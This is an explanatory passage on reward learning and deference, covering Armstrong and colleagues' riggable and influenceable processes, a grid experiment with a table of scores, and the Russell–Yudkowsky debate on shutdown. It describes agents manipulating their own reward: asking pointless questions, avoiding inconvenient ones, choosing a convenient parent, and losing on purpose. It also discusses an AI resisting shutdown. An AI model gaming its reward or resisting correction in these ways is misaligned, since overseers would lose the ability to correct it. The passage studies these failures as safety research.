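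*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. It calls the learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function the agent expects, on average, to end up with, and unriggable if that average is the same for every policy. Asking the leading question changes the average, since it raises the chance of "station" from 50% to 100%.

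An agent can still gain by manipulating its reward when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward for winning. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to receive the opponent's reward instead. Whether or not it does, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

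The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward depends only on facts about the world. Let μ be a possible world and R a possible reward function. Then

P(R | what has happened) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | what has happened)

What the agent does and hears can only serve as evidence about which world it is in. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The reverse holds, in terms of averages, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

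The researchers tested these ideas on a small grid, where an agent can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker's money is worth 10 if banker is the right career, the doctor's stethoscope is worth 1 if doctor is, and each step costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, its reward is the average of the two careers' rewards. A second, "counterfactual" agent takes the right career to be whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her. In the table, both agents' scores are based on her answer.

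| What the agent knows in advance | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
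| They will agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first two cases are riggable. In the first, the agent asks a pointless question because the answer makes the banker's reward count, even though it already knows what the mother will say. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that, in a simpler version, it would ask her even if asking carried an extra penalty of 1. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would take away its chance of the larger reward. Counting questions would show too many in the first case and too few in the second, but the same flaw causes both. The third case is unriggable but influenceable, since the agent can choose a convenient parent over the right one, and only the last case is uninfluenceable.

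The counterfactual agent avoids the problem because its actions can't change what counts as the right answer. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to follow instructions in an envelope. If someone will write the instructions in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. But it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it must follow the instructions someone would have written had it never been switched on.

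An ideal assistance game meets the stronger condition because θ is fixed before play begins and the human's replies are only evidence about it. Training on a simulated user's hidden goal also meets it, if the program scores the booking against that goal. Training on ratings from real users doesn't, because the agent can influence the rating. Adding or removing a question bonus doesn't change whether a training setup meets the condition.

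### What each side concedes

The debate over deference is mainly between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original assistance-game paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten reports an exchange in which both made concessions. Russell accepts that telling an AI to look for human values doesn't guarantee it will find them. He argues that giving this instruction is still much easier than writing all the values down, as it is easier to write a method for finding square roots than to guess the root of a trillion-digit number.

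Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress. He thinks a rule that could correctly learn human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, though he says nobody knows such a rule. He doesn't accept that this approach helps people switch off an AI that has learned the wrong thing, because that AI would still do better, by its own standards, to extract the information it needs and carry on. Russell maintains that the AI would let itself be switched off, since it starts with broad uncertainty and narrows it only gradually.

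Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether anyone can build such an agent. Russell says the doubts apply to deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with methods that are easier to program. Yudkowsky grants that developers can train some powerful systems to pursue simple goals in well-defined artificial environments, but says this doesn't show how to make a system pursue goals about things in the outside world. Training a language model on outcomes can reward it for acting like an uncertain assistant without ensuring that it keeps explicit probabilities about what the user wants.

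Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Their remedy would therefore require designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", which is awkward if they expect to make mistakes and want to correct them later. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.
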